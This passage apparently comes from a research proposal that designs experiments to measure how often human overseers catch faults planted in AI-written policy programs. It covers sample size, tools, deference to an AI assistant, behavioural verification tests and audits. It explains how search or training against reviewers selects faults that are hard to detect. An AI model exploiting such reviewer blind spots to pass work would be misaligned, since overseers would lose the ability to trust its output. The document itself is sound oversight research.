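Each overseer judges 16 policies, each for a different intent, with one sound and one faulty policy in each of the eight versions. No overseer sees both the sound and the faulty policy from the same pair, because comparing them would reveal the fault. The researchers rotate the assignments so that every policy gets exactly two verdicts.

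Suppose they want to know whether nesting changes the hit rate. They compare 384 verdicts on flat faulty policies with 384 on nested ones. The uncertainty in the difference has three sources:

```
chance in single verdicts:            4 × 0.25 / 768  = 0.00130
effect varies between intents:        0.15² / 48      = 0.00047
effect varies between overseers:      0.10² / 96      = 0.00010

standard error = square root of the sum               = 0.043
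smallest difference it would usually detect = 2.8 × 0.043 = 0.12
```

The figure 0.25 is the variance of a yes/no result with even odds. The figures 0.15 and 0.10 are guesses at the standard deviation of nesting's effect between intents and between overseers. Multiplying by 2.8 gives the difference that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. The plan could detect a change of about 12 percentage points, such as a fall from 56% to 44%. It has the same power for length and names.

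The test is much weaker on other questions. It could detect whether nesting does more harm when names are neutral only if the effect were at least 20 points. Each type of fault appears in only 12 intents, so if hit rates vary between intents with a standard deviation of 25 points, the test could detect a difference between two types only if it were about 30 points or more.

Adding overseers would not solve this. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) explain in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that an experiment with too few stimuli may need an impossible number of participants. On the assumptions above, an experiment with eight intents could not reliably detect a nesting effect below about 15 points, however many people took part. Intents will probably also vary more in difficulty than overseers do in ability. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) describe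 an experiment on judging an AI's answers in which question difficulty varied almost three times as much as participants' ability.

The formula is only a starting point. Brysbaert and Stevens compared a similar formula with repeated simulations on real data and found it too optimistic. The researchers should therefore simulate the whole experiment using figures from a pilot. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* describes software for this and advises recruiting a few more people than the number the simulation gives.

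### Average faults and selected faults

If researchers plant faults at random, the hit rate averages easy and hard faults together. In real use, the faults that reviewers approve are mostly hard to detect.

Suppose overseers catch 90% of easy faults and 10% of hard ones, and the researchers plant equal numbers of each. The overseers' hit rate is 50%, but 90% of the faulty policies they miss have hard faults. If similar overseers reviewed those missed policies, they would catch only 18%. A gap this wide between easy and hard faults is plausible, because the incorrect assertions Kaufman and Murali used varied widely in difficulty.

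A search or training process can apply this selection many times, which is the problem Wen and colleagues studied. Even a precisely measured hit rate on random faults would then be weak evidence about the resulting programs.

A second round of the test could give some idea of how much the hit rate falls when faults are selected for being hard to spot. The researchers take the 12 faults that overseers missed most often and show them to a new group. They need new people because some of these faults will have looked hard by chance, so the original verdicts would exaggerate how hard they are to spot. Researchers should report both hit rates. The second still reflects only one round of selection, so long training against the same reviewers could lower the rate further.

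### What help to compare

Overseers will often have more than the text of a program. The researchers could give five groups of 96 people the same policies and the same time:

| Group | What the overseer can use |
|---|---|
| Reading | The program |
| Reading and running | The program, and its action in any state the overseer enters |
| Reading and comparing | The program, and states in which it differs from another candidate |
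| Reading with an assistant | The program, and an AI model's verdict and explanation |
| Running only | The policy's action in any state the overseer enters, but no program text |

Assigning each tool to a separate group prevents habits learned with one tool from affecting how people use another. The plan could detect a difference of about 11 points in hit rate between any two groups, if the benefit of a tool varies between intents as much as the effect of nesting does.

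Running the code should prevent most misreading, because the computer works out the policy's action in a given state. The overseer still has to think of which states to test. In a bug-repair experiment, *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) had people choose among candidate repairs either by inspecting the list or by using tools, one of which let them compare how the candidates behaved when run. That comparison reduced debugging time by about a third. But participants knew there was a bug, so they did not have to decide whether anything was wrong.

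Automatic comparison can show overseers the situations in which programs would act differently. Zhao and colleagues had 107 people choose smart-home programs that met a stated goal. Some saw only the rules or the differences in their text, while others saw these situations. The text was enough for short programs, but for long and complex ones, significantly more people chose correctly when they saw the situations, and they took no longer.

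Researchers have to be careful about how a tool finds the states it shows overseers. A tool with the hidden table of acceptable actions could reject every faulty policy by itself, so its counterexamples would leave the overseer nothing to verify. The tool should have only what it would have in practice, such as another policy for the same job. That second policy should sometimes share the fault and sometimes differ in ways the intent permits. Otherwise, any difference between the two policies would reveal the fault.

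### When people gain by deferring

An overseer and an AI assistant may do better together than either would alone, even if the overseer never judges the assistant's verdicts. Suppose an overseer knows the right verdict on 40 of 100 policies and guesses on the rest, which gives 70 correct verdicts on average. The assistant is right 75% of the time, whether or not the overseer knows the verdict. If the overseer keeps the 40 known verdicts and copies the assistant's on the other 60, the pair gets 40 + 45 = 85 right, although the overseer has caught none of the assistant's 15 mistakes on those 60 policies.

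Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed 399 attempts to answer factual questions. Accuracy was highest among people who sent no messages, and people who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly.

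This pattern is consistent with a strategy of answering when you know and deferring when you don't, but harder questions may instead have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The researchers found no such pattern in a second task, about long stories that people had no time to read in full. They point out that the strategy would have been little use there, since participants could seldom have known the answer themselves.

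The paper's experiments found no overall benefit from two simple kinds of help. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions with a model's assistance. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that these arguments did improve accuracy when the model was wrong.

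In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw the model's answer, knowing that it was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Those who received suggestions got 73% right, the others got 74%, and the model got 75%. After their research, people in both groups had become more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the errors. The models were old and the participants were not specialists, so these percentages are a poor guide to how programmers would do with a current assistant.

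The results show that an assisted group needs more than one control. If researchers compared it only with people who read alone, they would credit the overseers with the assistant's knowledge. They also need the assistant's own verdicts on the same policies, and the score overseers would get by deferring to the assistant whenever they were unsure. To calculate that score, researchers ask each overseer for a verdict and a confidence rating before revealing the assistant's answer. They keep the verdicts above a confidence level fixed in advance and replace the rest with the assistant's. If the assisted overseers score no higher than this mixture, there is no evidence that they evaluated what the assistant told them.

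The most informative policies are those the assistant judges incorrectly. A current model given the written intent would probably judge almost all of these small programs correctly, so the researchers would have to collect extra cases in which it errs. Some earlier experiments produced many errors by having a model argue for the wrong answer half the time, but Recchia and colleagues note that this can't show how people behave when they know the model is usually right. It would be better to collect real errors and weight the results by how often the assistant makes them.

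The groups must also be large enough to detect the effect being tested. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of AI help with understanding Java, analysed data from 20 students. The paper estimates that it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.66 or more.

### A driving test for policies

If the group that runs policies without reading them catches as many faults as the group that reads them, being able to read the program has not helped people check it.

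Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, developed a theory of such behavioural tests. They wanted a kind of driving test, a short set of questions that would show whether any robot's policy serves a person's values. They represent those values as a reward function, which gives each state a score. A policy is aligned to within ε if, from every starting state, it does almost as well as the best possible policy:

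```
V*(s) - V(s) <= ε     for every state s
```

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward any policy could get from state s, by the person's standards, and V(s) is the expected total reward of the robot's policy from that state. When ε is 0, the robot's policy has to be as good as the best one.

A short test can prove this if two assumptions hold. The robot must act rationally, meaning it always picks the best action according to some reward function of its own. Both reward functions must also be weighted sums of the same features. The robot's values are then a list of weights, and each answer rules out some of the possible lists. In one example, a robot crosses an island on which the goal is worth 50 points, each ordinary square is worth -1 and each water square is worth -50. The test needs only two questions, each asking which of two routes the robot prefers. One checks that it would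 rather reach the goal than wander, and the other that it would rather cross land than water. Any robot that satisfies the assumptions and answers both questions this way is aligned on that island.

The guarantee does not hold if the tester can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is then impossible, because a policy that chooses at random may act differently the next time. For that case, they propose ways to choose revealing states to test, but a misaligned robot can pass the resulting tests. They also tried building tests from preferences instead of a written reward function. With simulated preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot with preferences from real people, the test was 72% accurate.

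This theory only partly fits policy programs. If the text shows that a program contains no randomness and no memory, one query per state is enough to establish what it does, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to small policies. But a program may not pursue a consistent goal, and then its answers in some states are a poor guide to its answers in others. No question about preferences would have revealed the rolling-mill controller's fault, for example. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural tests in general reveal nothing about behaviour outside the situations they cover.

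Inspecting the code does not require assuming that the policy is rational, and the code covers every state, including those nobody would think to test. However, inspection guarantees nothing, because the reader may miss a fault. If a fault affects 1% of states, ten random queries will find it about 10% of the time. Overseers who choose queries based on what the policy is meant to do should do better, and the experiment would show whether those who read the code do better still.

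### Objections to the test

The programs are artificial in that they are short, each faulty one has a single fault, and the overseers did not choose to work on them. Comparisons between versions or groups may well hold for real policies, but the hit rates themselves may not. The researchers could add some policies that came from real searches and whose faults were discovered later.

An organisation could also test whether people understand its own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick important pieces of AI research and have the people responsible explain them without AI assistance. If those people can't, work on that piece stops until they can. Such an audit uses real material and gives people a strong reason to pay attention. But the auditors haven't planted any faults, so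 they can grade the explanations but can't measure how often these people miss faults. The audit would therefore work well alongside a test with planted faults.

Participants in the test know that some policies are faulty, so they may read more suspiciously than they would at work. Fregnan and colleagues left the aim of their code review study out of the invitation, but people asked to judge 16 policies will guess what this test is for. Their suspicion will probably make the hit rate too high. That makes a poor result more convincing, since overseers who miss many faults when they expect them will probably miss at least as many when they don't. The researchers could estimate the size of this effect by adding a group for whom only 2 of the 16 policies are faulty. With 96 people, this group would give 192 verdicts on faulty policies, enough to detect a fall of about 14 percentage points in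 the hit rate.

The test needs a complete table of acceptable actions, but nobody can write down everything they want from a policy, so the score covers only faults against a stated intent. The researchers could partly address this by not telling overseers about a requirement that seems obvious, such as that the robot should not drop parcels. They would first ask people who know warehouses whether they agree with it. An overseer who rejects a policy for breaking this requirement has supplied part of the intent unprompted, as real overseers often must. Some overseers will raise sensible objections that the researchers had not foreseen. A panel should judge these without knowing who raised them, and if it finds a real problem with a policy, that policy should no longer count as sound.

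The last objection is cost. With training, each overseer needs about two and a half hours. At $50 an hour, the basic plan costs $12,000 in pay and all five groups cost $60,000, not counting bonuses or the work of writing 48 intents. A pilot with 16 intents and 16 overseers would cost about $2,000. It could detect only effects of nearly 30 points or more, but it would expose ambiguous intents and replace the guesses in the calculation with data.
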